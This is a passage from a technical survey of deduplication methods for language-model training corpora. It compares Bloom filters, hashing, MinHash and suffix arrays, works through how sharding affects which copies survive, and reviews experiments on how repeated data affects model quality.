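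Even then, the program wrongly deleted only about 8 GB because of the 80% rule. A completely new paragraph of 100 n-grams would have about 39 false matches, well short of the 80 needed for deletion. The paragraphs at risk are already mostly repeated text, so a few false matches can push them over the limit. With the loosest setting and a filter planned for 30 billion n-grams, the loss grew to 79 GB, about 8% of the text that the better filters kept. The team measured only how much text survived in these trials, so two runs that both kept 944 GB may not have kept the same paragraphs.

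Gowtham and colleagues chose the setting with 100 billion n-grams and a rate of 10⁻³. They note that a single filter for all 116 Common Crawl snapshots would not fit in memory. If the other snapshots were as large as these two, the filter would have to hold up to 35 trillion n-grams and would take about 63 TB. They would have to split the corpus into shards, as developers do with suffix arrays, and would again miss copies in different shards.

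In version (b) of the running example, where different pages contain the same 100-token passage, the filter works well if the passage is its own paragraph. The first copy goes into the filter, and the program deletes the other 999. If the passage is half of a longer paragraph whose other half is new, only about half of the n-grams match, and the program keeps every copy. The filter also tolerates small edits. If a copy differs from an earlier one in three scattered words, at least 81 of its 96 5-grams (84%) still match, and the program deletes it. A suffix array can miss the same copy, because the edits may leave no run of 50 matching tokens.

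### Hashing lines and paragraphs

Splitting each document at its line breaks or sentence ends, hashing each piece and counting identical hashes takes even fewer computing resources. The older CCNet pipeline, which Khan and colleagues describe, converts the text to lower case, removes special characters and hashes every line. If a line has 25 tokens on average, 15 trillion tokens make 600 billion lines, and 16-byte hashes for all of them take about 10 TB. The hashes can be split across machines, with each hash determining which machine receives its line, so identical lines always reach the same machine. This gives an exact count for the whole corpus, which neither a sharded suffix array nor a Bloom filter provides.

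The program finds a repeat only if it fills a whole piece. It misses a passage that starts partway through one line and ends partway through another, or sits inside a longer paragraph. It also misses repeats that differ by a single character, because their hashes differ.

Removing repeated paragraphs can still leave a lot of duplicate text in a corpus. Lee and colleagues found one 61-word string 61,036 times in C4, even though, they report, its makers had already hashed every paragraph and removed the repeats. The string began in the middle of a sentence about wedding designs, and the text before it presumably differed from page to page.

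Cutting the text into smaller pieces finds more repeats. When Wang and colleagues split their corpus into sentences instead of lines, the share of text in repeated pieces rose from 45.8% to 57.1%. Some of the increase is coincidence, because short sentences are more likely to recur without being copied. The team therefore merged pieces shorter than 32 characters with the text that followed.

The same team compared several methods on FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages chosen for their educational value. Document-level deduplication had already reduced it to 1.01 trillion tokens. Suffix arrays built shard by shard removed another 7%. Hashing lines and sentences across the whole corpus and keeping one copy of each removed 21%. A rule that kept more copies of short or rare pieces removed 10%. Hashing found much more than suffix arrays, probably because it could match pieces shorter than 50 tokens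 and copies in different shards.

Hashing can also work without line breaks. *MAP-Neo* (2024), which documents a family of bilingual models, describes hashing the 50-character run starting at each character. The developers chose this method because their data did not fit in one machine's memory. Like a suffix array, it finds repeats that start anywhere. It also needs a hash for almost every character, so at eight bytes per hash, 60 TB of English text would produce 480 TB of hashes. Fifty characters are only about 12 English tokens, so many matches are ordinary phrases. The pipeline therefore joins the matching runs into longer strings before deciding what to delete.

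### Searching for passages that nearly match

All these methods rely on identical pieces of text. A search for near-duplicate passages must also allow for small changes, and it has many more candidates to consider. A page of 1,000 tokens contains only 951 passages of exactly 50 tokens, but about 450,000 of 50 tokens or more. Most near-duplicate searches look for a short exact match and try to extend it in both directions, using rules of thumb to decide when to stop.

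Some newer methods apply MinHash to every passage on the page. They avoid computing 450,000 signatures by using a shortcut that *Near-Duplicate Text Alignment under Weighted Jaccard Similarity* (2025) describes. Suppose the token at position 300 has the lowest hash among the tokens from position 120 to position 410. Every passage that starts between 120 and 300 and ends between 300 and 410 then has the same minimum, so the program can store these 20,091 passages as a single record, called a compact window. For passages of at least t tokens in a text of n tokens, the average number of windows grows only in proportion to n/t. With n = 1,000 and t = 50, that is around 20 windows for each hash function.

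This makes it feasible to find altered copies of a given passage in a very large collection. Peng, Wang and Deng (2023) developed such a search in *Near-Duplicate Sequence Search at Scale for Large Language Model Memorization Evaluation* to check how much of a model's output comes from its training data. Deduplicating a whole corpus is a bigger task, because every passage in it is a possible query. The index would also be large. With one window per 50 tokens for each of 64 hash functions, 15 trillion tokens would give about 19 trillion windows, or nearly 200 TB at ten bytes each. Near-duplicate passage search is now roughly as expensive as building an exact suffix array, a great improvement on millions of years but still too expensive for most developers.

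### Damage to the documents

Removing a repeated passage, unlike removing a whole duplicate document, changes the text of the document that contained it. Suffix-array matching ignores sentence boundaries, so a cut can start or end mid-sentence. One string that Lee and colleagues found 5,358 times in C4 begins with "is a great place to begin your search" and ends with "available to help with your". Deleting it joins the start of one sentence to the end of another.

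Several cuts close together can also leave scraps of text between them. The Olmo developers' program deletes some of these scraps too. It removes a whole stretch of text if the stretch begins and ends with repeated strings and repeats make up at least 80% of it. Up to a fifth of the deleted stretch may be unique. On a page built from a template, that fifth may contain the only information specific to that page, such as a price or a place name.

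Wang and colleagues took the opposite approach. Their program deletes a run of repeated pieces only if it is at least 100 characters long. It also treats blocks of code as single units, because removing a line from the middle of a program can break it.

Lee and colleagues warn that deduplication can also remove text crediting a source, because that text is often the same on many pages. If the rest of the page stays, a model may learn the content without learning where it came from. They did not measure how often this happens.

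False matches also cause losses. A Bloom filter can remove an original paragraph made up of stock phrases. Wang and colleagues replace numbers with a placeholder, which can cause lines that state different facts to be treated as duplicates. Removing more text does not always produce a better model. In their comparison, keeping one copy of each piece removed the most text, but the resulting model scored lower on average than the models trained on the two versions with less text removed.

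### Comparing the methods

The memory figures below are for 15 trillion tokens, or about 60 TB of text, except in the row on Olmo 3.

| Method | Unit | Memory or storage | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One suffix array | Any string above a minimum length | 360 TB, or 90 TB if it lists only token starts | Exact repeats that start anywhere | Altered copies and shorter strings |
| Suffix arrays in shards, as for *Olmo 3* | Strings of 500 bytes or more | About 3.7 TB for each of 57 shards | Exact repeats within a shard | Copies in different shards, altered copies and shorter strings |
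| Hashes of overlapping windows, as in *MAP-Neo* | 50 characters | 480 TB, spread over many machines | Exact repeats that start anywhere | Copies with frequent small changes |
| Bloom filter, as used by Gowtham and colleagues | N-grams, counted by paragraph | 18 TB at 1% false matches, 27 TB at 0.1% | Paragraphs made up mostly of earlier text, even with small edits | Short repeats in long paragraphs, and reworded copies |
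| Hashes of lines or sentences, as used by Wang and colleagues | Whole lines or sentences | About 10 TB, spread over many machines | Identical pieces anywhere in the corpus | Repeats that do not fill a whole piece, and most altered copies |
| MinHash over all passages | Any passage above a minimum length | Roughly 200 TB | Copies with some words changed | Paraphrases and translations |

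## How splitting the corpus decides which copies remain

To find every copy of a text, a program has to search the whole corpus at once, which takes more memory than most developers have. According to *SlimPajama-DC* (2023), a MinHash search across all the sources of one corpus needed 1.4 TB of memory at its peak, and most developers search each source separately to save resources. Gowtham and colleagues fitted two Common Crawl snapshots into one Bloom filter, but all 116 would not have fit. Developers therefore split the corpus by date, by source or at random, and deduplicate each part on its own. The program never compares copies in different parts, so the split affects how many copies the model is trained on.

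Deduplicating a corpus in separate parts can leave many copies in place. *Olmo 3* reports that removing exact copies within each of 104 snapshots eliminated 24% of the documents, and that searching all the snapshots together then eliminated another 43% of the original number. Stopping after the first step would have left nearly two-thirds of the exact duplicates in the corpus. *DataComp-LM* reports a similar pattern for a Bloom filter, which removed 29% of the tokens from a pool of 114 billion and 46% from a pool of 569 billion.

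Comparing the parts with one another can find copies that were split between them, but it takes more computation. *The Nordic Pile* (2023) describes splitting a corpus of Scandinavian languages and Icelandic into 40 GB shards, half of what memory could hold, and deduplicating every pair of shards. A terabyte of text makes 25 such shards, or 300 pairs, whereas deduplicating 80 GB shards separately takes only 13 runs. For *Sailor* (2024), a family of models for South-East Asian languages, the developers split the corpus into chunks, deduplicated each chunk, recombined them and repeated the process, for three rounds in total. Repeating it helps only if the documents are grouped differently each time. With ten random chunks, two copies have a one in ten chance of being in the same chunk in each round, so 73% of such pairs would remain after three rounds. *CCNet* (2019) describes a pipeline that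 splits a snapshot into about 1,600 shards and lets the developer choose whether to compare each shard with the paragraph hashes of one, several or all of them.

### How many copies survive a random split

Wang and colleagues worked out how many copies to expect after a random split. Suppose that a passage has C copies, that each copy lands in one of N shards at random, and that the program deletes every copy that shares a shard with another. A given copy survives only if all the other C − 1 copies land elsewhere. Each of them does so with probability 1 − 1/N, so the copy survives with probability (1 − 1/N)^(C−1). Multiplying by the number of copies gives the expected number that remain:

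E(copies kept) = C(1 − 1/N)^(C−1)

Many programs instead keep one copy in each shard that has any. A shard receives no copies with probability (1 − 1/N)^C, so the expected number of shards with at least one copy, and hence of copies kept, is:

E(copies kept) = N(1 − (1 − 1/N)^C)

With 100 shards, the two rules give these results:

| Copies in the corpus | Kept if a copy survives only when alone in its shard | Kept if one copy survives per shard |
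|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.98 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 37 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 100 |
| 10,000 | Practically 0 | 100 |

Passages with few copies mostly survive under both rules, because the copies seldom land in the same shard. A passage with ten copies keeps at least nine of them on average, even after the developer deduplicates every shard. For passages with many copies, the result depends on the rule. If the program keeps one copy per shard, the number of survivors rises with the number of copies until it reaches the number of shards. If it keeps only copies that are alone in their shard, the number of survivors peaks when there are about as many copies as shards, and then falls. Under this second rule, a passage with 100 copies keeps 37 on average, while one with 1,000 copies disappears entirely about 96% of the time.

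The last stage of the *Olmo 3* pipeline deletes every occurrence of a string of at least 500 bytes that appears more than once in a shard, so a string that long survives only in shards where it appears once. By contrast, Bloom filters, and MinHash pipelines that keep one document from each duplicate group, leave one copy per shard.

In version (b) of the running example, 1,000 different pages contain the same 100-token passage. If the passage is its own paragraph, a Bloom filter run separately on each of 100 random shards leaves about 100 copies. The last stage of the Olmo pipeline leaves all 1,000 because the passage is too short for it to match. If the passage had 150 tokens, it would be long enough, and with 56 shards the expected number of remaining copies would be about 0.00002.

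Version (a), where the whole page is a copy, shows how several stages combine. Suppose the 1,000 pages differ slightly, so the exact search misses them. The Olmo developers ran MinHash separately on 32 shards and kept one page per group, which would leave 32 pages if MinHash recognised every match. If the next stage distributes these pages at random over 56 new shards, about 18 of them will be alone. The other 14 or so will land in a shard with at least one other copy and lose the long strings they share.

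### When the split is not random

Wang and colleagues point out that their formula assumes random assignment and that shards built by source may behave differently. If each shard holds one snapshot, and the crawler fetched the same unchanged page once for each of 100 snapshots, no shard contains two copies and all 100 survive under either rule. A random split would have left 63 under the rule of one copy per shard and 37 under the stricter rule. If all 100 copies come from a single snapshot, one survives under the one-copy rule and none under the stricter rule.

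Splitting by website has the opposite effect on copies on a single site. If a notice appears on 1,000 pages of one site, all the copies go into the same shard, which keeps one or none. If the notice appears once on each of 1,000 sites, and the developer assigns whole sites to shards at random, the formulas apply again. If the developer assigns individual pages at random, the number of sites the copies come from makes no difference.

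Partial clustering falls between these extremes. If 100 copies can land in only ten of the 100 shards, N is effectively 10. The one-copy-per-shard rule then leaves ten copies instead of 63, and the stricter rule leaves practically none instead of 37. Estimating how many copies survive therefore requires knowing where and when they appeared, as well as how many there were.

Some developers split the corpus by date because they want to keep certain copies. *Krutrim LLM* (2024), which describes a model for Indian languages, notes that about two billion of the three billion pages in a typical snapshot have appeared in earlier ones. The model's developers deduplicated one or two years of snapshots at a time because they thought comparing all 93 snapshots would remove too much text. A page that stayed online for ten years could therefore keep five to ten copies.

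### FineWeb's comparison of snapshots

The best-known test of such a split comes from the FineWeb corpus. Penedo and colleagues began with 96 snapshots, which contained about 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering. They expected deduplicating everything together to give the best model, so they first worked backwards from the newest snapshot, removing any document that matched one already kept. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens in total. They then deduplicated each snapshot separately with the same MinHash settings, which left 20 trillion tokens.

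To compare the results, they trained models of 1.71 billion parameters on random samples of 350 billion tokens and averaged the scores on eight benchmarks. They trained two models for each version of the data, with different samples and starting values, to reduce the influence of chance. They also tried adding four lighter forms of global deduplication to the version with separate snapshots:

| Deduplication | Tokens left | Benchmark result |
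|---|---|---|
| All snapshots together | 4 trillion | Little better than no deduplication, and far below RefinedWeb |
| Each snapshot separately | 20 trillion | Equal to RefinedWeb |
| Each snapshot, then one document per web address | 5.6 trillion | Worse than each snapshot alone |
| Each snapshot, then one copy of each line | 4.4 trillion | Worse |
| Each snapshot, then one copy of each run of three lines | 3.7 trillion | Worse |
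| Each snapshot, then one copy of each line of ten words or more, dropping documents left with fewer than three sentences | 2.9 trillion | Worse |

To find out why the global version did badly, the team examined the oldest part of the corpus, a snapshot from 2013. Global deduplication had kept about 31 billion tokens of it and removed about 460 billion. The team deduplicated the removed text separately, which left 171 billion tokens. It then trained one model on this text and another on the kept text. The model trained on the removed text scored higher. The kept text also contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

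Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing copies from groups of hundreds of thousands. Removing copies from groups of fewer than about 100, roughly the number of snapshots, may do harm. A page that stays online and keeps its text appears in many snapshots, while much spam appears in only one. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 lasting pages, each in 20 snapshots, and 1,000 short-lived pages, each in one. If each snapshot is deduplicated separately, the lasting pages account for 20,000 of 21,000 documents, or 95%, but if all the snapshots are deduplicated together, they account for half.

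The experiment supports this account, but the test on the 2013 snapshot exaggerates the difference. The team worked backwards from the newest snapshot, so the oldest one kept only pages with no later match. The corpus still contained matches for the better pages in newer snapshots. The test shows that pages with later copies are better on average than pages without them.

The training runs also provide little evidence of how much repetition harms a model. A sample of 350 billion tokens is only 1.75% of the 20 trillion in the corpus. A page with a copy in all 96 snapshots would therefore appear in the sample 1.7 times on average, but 96 times in a full pass over the corpus. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and illustrate it with a simulation of 100 identical snapshots, in which a small sample contains hardly any repeats. Their models thus benefited from the larger share of lasting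 pages, but were trained without most of the repetition that a full run would include.

### Whether the finding held

*DataComp-LM* reports a direct test of the number of shards, with a different result. Its developers took a tenth of their web pool and ran the same Bloom filter on it twice, once in 32 shards and once in a single shard. They then used a classifier to select the best documents from each version and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on an equal amount of each. The single-shard model scored 41.7 on their main set of benchmarks, and the 32-shard model scored 40.6. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the scores were 27.1 and 26.3, both close to the 25 expected from guessing. These differences are too small to show that one shard is better, but they give no sign that global deduplication does harm when a strong quality filter follows it.

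The developers still chose 100 shards of about 700 GB for the final corpus, DCLM-Baseline. Splitting made the work easier to spread across machines and left more text. In the test above, they projected that 32 shards would yield 3.9 trillion tokens and one shard would yield 1.3 trillion. A global MinHash search would have removed 85% of the documents in the finished corpus. Some of these matches remained because MinHash and a Bloom filter detect duplicates differently, but many probably remained because of the split. Since the corpus trained good models anyway, the developers suggest that only large amounts of duplication do harm, or that global deduplication removes many good documents, but they did not test either idea.

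The same search found nothing to remove in the released part of RefinedWeb. FineWeb matched RefinedWeb only after its parts were deduplicated separately, so a corpus almost free of near-duplicates can evidently train a competitive model.

Later that year, NVIDIA's developers returned to global deduplication because they needed more distinct text. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) estimated that only 1.0 trillion of DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens were unique, and only 0.2 trillion of FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion. Training on 15 trillion tokens from either corpus would repeat the same documents many times. The team searched all 99 snapshots together for near-duplicate documents, but removed repeated passages only within each eighth of a snapshot. The resulting corpus had 4.4 trillion unique tokens of web text, plus 1.9 trillion that language models had generated from it.

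They then trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens, 73% of them from the corpus being tested. The model trained on Nemotron-CC averaged 57.8 on ten benchmarks, compared with 57.0 for DCLM-Baseline and 53.2 for FineWeb-Edu. The corpora also differ in their quality filters and use of synthetic text, so the scores don't isolate the effect of deduplication, but they do show that a globally deduplicated corpus can be competitive.

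The FineWeb team also changed its approach in *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), a corpus covering more than 1,000 languages. The team deduplicated each language across all snapshots and recorded the size of every duplicate group. In nine test languages, models trained on the deduplicated text generally scored higher, though some languages showed little or no gain. The team's quality filters later removed the largest shares of documents with no copies and documents with the most copies. Documents with a moderate number of copies tended to be the best, which fits the earlier explanation. Repeating documents from the best group sizes up to ten times raised the scores further.

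*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a similar method for a corpus of European Portuguese. Its developers deduplicated each source collection separately, then gave more weight to documents from larger groups of duplicates. They capped the weight for very large groups, which are often spam or boilerplate. In both corpora, the developers can choose how often to repeat a document, so the number of copies doesn't depend on how the corpus was split.

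Other evidence supports using copies as a sign of quality, within limits. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* combined public corpora for each of Arabic, Turkish and Hindi and selected documents that appeared in at least two corpora. In Arabic, a model trained on this selection scored 0.161, compared with 0.154 for the best single corpus, ArabicWeb24. But nearly 94% of ArabicWeb24's documents survived deduplication against the other corpora, so most of its text was good despite having no copies in them. Its developers had filtered it specifically for Arabic. A document without copies is more likely to be junk in a loosely filtered crawl than in a carefully filtered one.

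Further deduplication clearly helped in *Primus* (2025). Its developers used a classifier to select cybersecurity pages from FineWeb, and found many duplicates left over from the separate snapshots. Deduplication shrank the most relevant text from 1.21 billion tokens to 0.23 billion. The control was 0.23 billion tokens drawn at random from the text with duplicates. A model trained on the deduplicated text did significantly better on cybersecurity questions than one trained on the control. Because the two sets were the same size, the control must have contained less distinct text, at most about two-thirds as much if documents in large and small groups of duplicates were equally long. The classifier had already removed most irrelevant pages, so there was less junk for deduplication to favour.

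Results on educational pages are less clear. Wang and colleagues used a global MinHash search to reduce a version of FineWeb-Edu from 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion, but a model trained on the smaller corpus scored slightly lower on average.

FineWeb's finding therefore applies to loosely filtered text, not to global deduplication in general. In such text, removing copies across the whole corpus increases the share of pages that nobody copied and that soon went offline. Developers can avoid the problem by filtering more strictly or by repeating good documents afterwards, and several later teams did one or both. Practice still varies. The Olmo developers, for example, searched the whole corpus for exact copies but searched for near-duplicates and repeated passages only within shards.

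### Which copy survives

A program that keeps one document from each duplicate group needs a rule for choosing it. The simplest is to keep the first. Son and colleagues describe keeping the document with the lowest index, and the pipeline in *Mix, MinHash, and Match* keeps the first in a fixed processing order so that repeated runs give the same corpus. A Bloom filter can only keep the first, because it never goes back to earlier documents. FineWeb used a random choice, which is still the default in Datatrove, the processing library that FineWeb's developers released.

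*Wieszcz-XIX* kept the longest document in each group of duplicates in its Polish corpus. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) did the same with a corpus of Somali web pages, in which 196,575 documents fell into 82,679 groups. Others keep the newest copy. The Olmo developers do this in their MinHash stage, and *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* does it too.

The choice of which copy to keep affects only the attached date and web address when the copies are exact duplicates, but with near-duplicates it can determine whether a passage reaches the model. Suppose ten sites carry the same 1,000-token article, and one of them adds a 100-token paragraph at the end. Measured on 5-grams, the longer page has a similarity of about 0.91 to the others, so MinHash will almost certainly group them. Keeping the longest page preserves the added paragraph, while a random choice preserves it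 one time in ten. Keeping the newest preserves it only if the crawler fetched that page last.

Keeping the longest copy of a page favours complete texts, but also pages with leftover menus or comments. Keeping the newest favours corrections and updates, and shifts the corpus towards recent dates, as happened with the Japanese pages. If the developer has split the corpus, the rule applies to each part separately, so the oldest, newest and intermediate versions of a page may all survive.

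### Chains of matches

Which document a pipeline keeps matters most when a group contains documents that are not really alike. This can happen when the pipeline chains matching pairs together, because two documents can each match a third without resembling each other. *Evolution of a Web-Scale Near Duplicate Image Detection System* (2022) illustrates this with a series of pictures in which a cat gradually turns into a dog, each a near-duplicate of the one before it.

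If someone replaces the text of a 1,000-word page 100 consecutive words at a time and saves each version, neighbouring versions will have a 5-gram similarity of about 0.81, enough to match at a threshold of 0.8. After ten steps, none of the original words are left. A program that joins matching pairs will still put all eleven versions into one group and keep only one, even though the first and last may have nothing in common.

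False matches make chains worse, because a single one can join two large groups. Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022), in *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, studied reprinted articles in historical American newspapers and warn that false links can merge unrelated groups of articles. *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval* (2017) reports that a check of about 10,000 supposed duplicate pairs in ROMIP, a Russian test collection, found four false groups of 50 to 60 documents each. Keeping only one document from each group would wrongly delete around 200 documents.

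Checking each pair before linking the two documents reduces false links. Lee and colleagues required a true Jaccard similarity above 0.8, then an edit similarity above 0.8. But these checks do not prevent chains like the one above, in which every link is a genuine match.

Preventing false matches requires checking the documents within each group. The Olmo developers compared every pair in groups of fewer than 500 documents. For larger groups, where that would take too long, they ran MinHash again with 200 bands of 31 rows instead of 26 bands of 11. This change lowers the chance of matching a pair with a similarity of 0.7 from about 40% to 0.3%, but it also misses more real duplicates. At a similarity of 0.8, the chance of a match falls from 90% to 18%. The second search used 3-grams instead of 5-grams, which usually raises a pair's similarity and so offsets some of this loss.

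Silcock and colleagues suggest community detection, which looks for clusters with many links inside them and cuts the few links between them. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026), on matching records that refer to the same person or business, proposes a test before any two groups merge. The program picks up to three typical members of each group, compares each one with those picked from the other group, and blocks the merge if any pair fails to match.

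Splitting the corpus also breaks some chains of matching documents, because two documents linked only through a third are not grouped together if the third is in another shard. A global search covers the whole corpus, so it finds more true duplicates but can also form longer chains.

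## How many copies a model should see

Finding the copies of a passage and deciding how many to keep are separate tasks, although many pipelines combine them. A Bloom filter, for example, can only keep the first copy, while a program that counts copies across the whole corpus lets the developer keep one, five or all of them. The best number depends on the developer's aim. A few extra copies of good text do little harm to a model's general ability and may improve it, but each exact copy makes the model more likely to reproduce the passage word for word.

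### The argument for keeping one copy

The argument for keeping exactly one copy has four premises:

1. Identical copies contain the same information, so deleting all but one loses nothing.
2. A model learns little from text it has already trained on.
3. A training run covers a fixed number of tokens, so every repeat takes the place of new text.
4. Repeats also do harm, because the model memorises them instead of learning general patterns.

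Identical copies contain the same words, but the number of copies can be a sign of a document's quality, as in FineWeb2. Deleting a repeated passage can also damage the page around it. Repeats displace new text only if the developer has more new text of similar quality. Developers need experiments to measure how much a model learns from repeats and how much harm they do. Both depend heavily on the number of repeats.

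### A small part repeated many times

The best-known evidence of harm from repetition comes from *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022). The team, at the AI company Anthropic, trained each model on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiment, 90% of the tokens were unique and the other 10% came from repeating a small set of documents. The team varied the size of this set, which changed how often it was repeated. For example, a set equal to 1% of the training tokens appeared 10 times, and a set equal to 0.01% appeared 1,000 times.

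Repetition did the most damage at an intermediate number of copies. An 800-million-parameter model did worst when 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times, making up 10% of the training text. It then predicted new text about as well as a model half its size. Leaving out that 10% would have hurt its performance much less.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts each token. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0, a 400-million-parameter model about 2.2, and a model that has memorised a text has a loss of 0 on it. Suppose that the larger model uses half its capacity to memorise the repeated tenth. Its average loss in training is then:

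0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so training favours memorisation even though the model gets worse at everything else. The model cannot memorise a very large repeated set, and memorising a tiny one takes little capacity. The measurements fit this account, since the damage peaked where the loss on the repeated text approached zero. Repetition also harmed some abilities more than others. When only 3% of tokens were repeated, at the most harmful number of repeats, models did as well on ordinary text as models about 1.15 times smaller. On a test of continuing a paragraph that had already appeared several times in the prompt, they did only as well as models three times smaller.

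All the models in that experiment trained on the same number of tokens, which was too many for the small ones and too few for the large ones. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with training runs scaled to each model's size, at 20 tokens per parameter in the standard setting. Loss again peaked at an intermediate number of repeats. The worst number of repeats raised the loss by only 1% to 4%, but small differences in loss take a lot of computation to make up. For the largest model, with 344 million parameters, repeats made up a tenth of the training tokens, and a run without them could have reached the same loss with 67% of the computation. The exact figure is uncertain because the conversion from loss to computation is based on only six training runs.

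The worst number of repeats fell from about 1,400 for a 34-million-parameter model to about 155 for a 344-million-parameter one. Extending the fitted curve gives about seven repeats for an 8-billion-parameter model and less than one for models above roughly 60 billion parameters, which is impossible. Chudnovsky and colleagues therefore treat the curve as a sign that larger models can memorise more, and do not use it to predict exact numbers for large models.

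### Everything repeated a few times

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) repeated the whole training set instead of a small part of it. They trained one model of 8.7 billion parameters once on 178 billion unique tokens, and another of the same size four times on 44 billion. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher. In smaller runs, training on the same data up to about four times made no significant difference to benchmark scores.

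They summarised more than 400 training runs in a formula for the amount of new text that repeated text is worth. If a corpus has U unique tokens and the model makes R extra passes after the first, the effective amount of data is:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

The constant R\* came out at about 15. With that value, four passes are as useful as 3.7 passes over new text, 16 passes are as useful as 10.5, and no number of passes is more useful than 16. The formula accounts for diminishing returns but not for harm, although some of the models got worse during training, including those that made 44 passes.

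These results do not conflict with those of Hernandez and colleagues, who also found that a few repeats did little damage. The two experiments differed greatly in how much text there was to memorise. The 8.7-billion-parameter model had 44 billion unique tokens, about five for each parameter. The 800-million-parameter model had a repeated set of 100 million tokens, one for every eight parameters, which was small enough for it to memorise over 100 repeats.

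It follows that four repeats are not safe for every model and every corpus. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for repetition to the standard formula for predicting loss. In its simplest form, the penalty is:

P × R × N / U

N is the number of parameters, and P is a constant fitted to the results. The penalty therefore grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its data. The team tested a more detailed version of this formula. With 500 million unique tokens and a fixed computing budget, the best choice under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula is a 950-million-parameter model trained for seven passes, while under the new one it is a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for three. The larger model predicted held-out text better, with a perplexity of 17.7 against 19.3 (lower is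 better).

*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), which covers code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical text, similarly reports that the best number of repeats of a fixed dataset approaches one as the model grows. The penalty for repetition also depends on the training method. Lovelace and colleagues cut it by about 70% with strong weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small and so discourages memorisation.

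Results are also mixed on whether removing duplicates improves benchmark scores. Muennighoff and colleagues removed every document in C4 that shared a run of 100 characters with another, then trained a model for four passes over the remaining 21 billion tokens. It did no better than a model trained on the text with duplicates. The same filter helped more on a noisier corpus.

### A rule based on frequency and length

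The experiments above repeated whole documents, or whole corpora, a set number of times. In a web corpus, some passages occur twice and others a million times, so the developer needs a rule for how many copies of each to keep. Wang and colleagues designed one that keeps more copies of short or fairly rare passages. Their samples suggested that long repeats are usually complete templates, disclaimers or copied passages, while short ones include titles and common phrases that people write independently.

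For a piece of text with C copies and a length of L characters, the rule sets the number to keep at:

T(C, L) = ⌈1 + (g(C) − 1) × α(L)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. The first part, g(C) = C(1 − 1/N)^(C−1), gives how many copies survive a random split into N shards if only copies that are alone in their shard are kept. The rule uses the shape of this curve without splitting anything, and the team set N to 33⅓. The second part, α(L) = 1 − L/512, shrinks the allowance as the text gets longer and is zero from 512 characters up.

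Take a 256-character piece with 10 copies. Then g(10) = 10 × 0.97⁹ ≈ 7.6, and α(256) = 0.5. The formula gives 1 + 6.6 × 0.5 = 4.3, which rounds up to 5, so the program keeps five copies and marks the other five for deletion. Other cases come out as follows:

| Copies in the corpus | 100 characters | 256 characters | 400 characters | 512 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
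| 33 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 100-token passage in the running example is about 400 characters long. If there were 1,000 identical copies, each its own piece of text, the rule would keep one.

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on FineWeb-Edu. They trained a model on each version of the corpus and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks. Each model had 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active per token, and trained on 294.9 billion tokens.

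| Deduplication | Tokens left | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No further deduplication | 6.28 trillion | 51.89 |
| MinHash only | 1.01 trillion | 51.51 |
| MinHash, then one copy of each piece | 800 billion | 52.14 |
| MinHash, then suffix arrays in shards | 937 billion | 52.79 |
| MinHash, then the adaptive rule | 905 billion | 52.90 |
| The adaptive rule without MinHash | Not given | 52.92 |

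The adaptive rule beat suffix arrays by 0.11 points, too little to show that it is better. Wang and colleagues report only one run for each version, so they give no measure of how much the average varies by chance. Individual scores clearly vary by more than 0.11 points. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the adaptive rule scored 33.5 with MinHash and 36.2 without it, although the two averages are almost the same. The adaptive rule and suffix arrays should also give similar results because the rule imitates the effect of splitting the corpus into shards.

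The lead over keeping one copy is larger, at 0.76 points. This comparison is the fairest test of the retention rule because both versions identify duplicates in the same way. However, more than 60% of the gap comes from one factual-question benchmark, Natural Questions, where the model trained on single copies scored 24.3 and the other model scored 28.1. The average gap on the remaining seven benchmarks is about 0.3 points.

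The number of copies in the corpus also differs from the number the model trained on. A run of 294.9 billion tokens covers about a third of the corpus produced by the adaptive rule, so a passage with five remaining copies appeared in training 1.6 times on average. The same run covers less than 5% of the original corpus, so a document there needed about 21 copies to appear once on average. The models therefore trained on few repeats of most passages, and the results mainly reflect which texts each version made more common, as in the FineWeb experiments.

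On a second corpus, of web pages containing code, the adaptive rule raised the average score on five benchmarks from 37.98 to 41.40. This gain is much larger, but the only baseline was the corpus without additional deduplication, so the result does not show whether keeping several copies was better than keeping one. Together, the results are reasonable evidence for removing repeated passages, but they only weakly support any particular number of copies.

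### Reweighting instead of deleting

A developer can also leave the documents in the corpus and change how often training samples them. *SoftDedup* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives each document a weight based on how predictable its wording is. The method counts runs of four tokens across the corpus and uses the counts to estimate the probability of each token given the three before it. The average over a document, called its commonness, is high if the document consists of frequent phrases. The method then sorts the documents into 20 groups by commonness and samples less often from the more common groups, with a tenfold difference between the highest and lowest weights.

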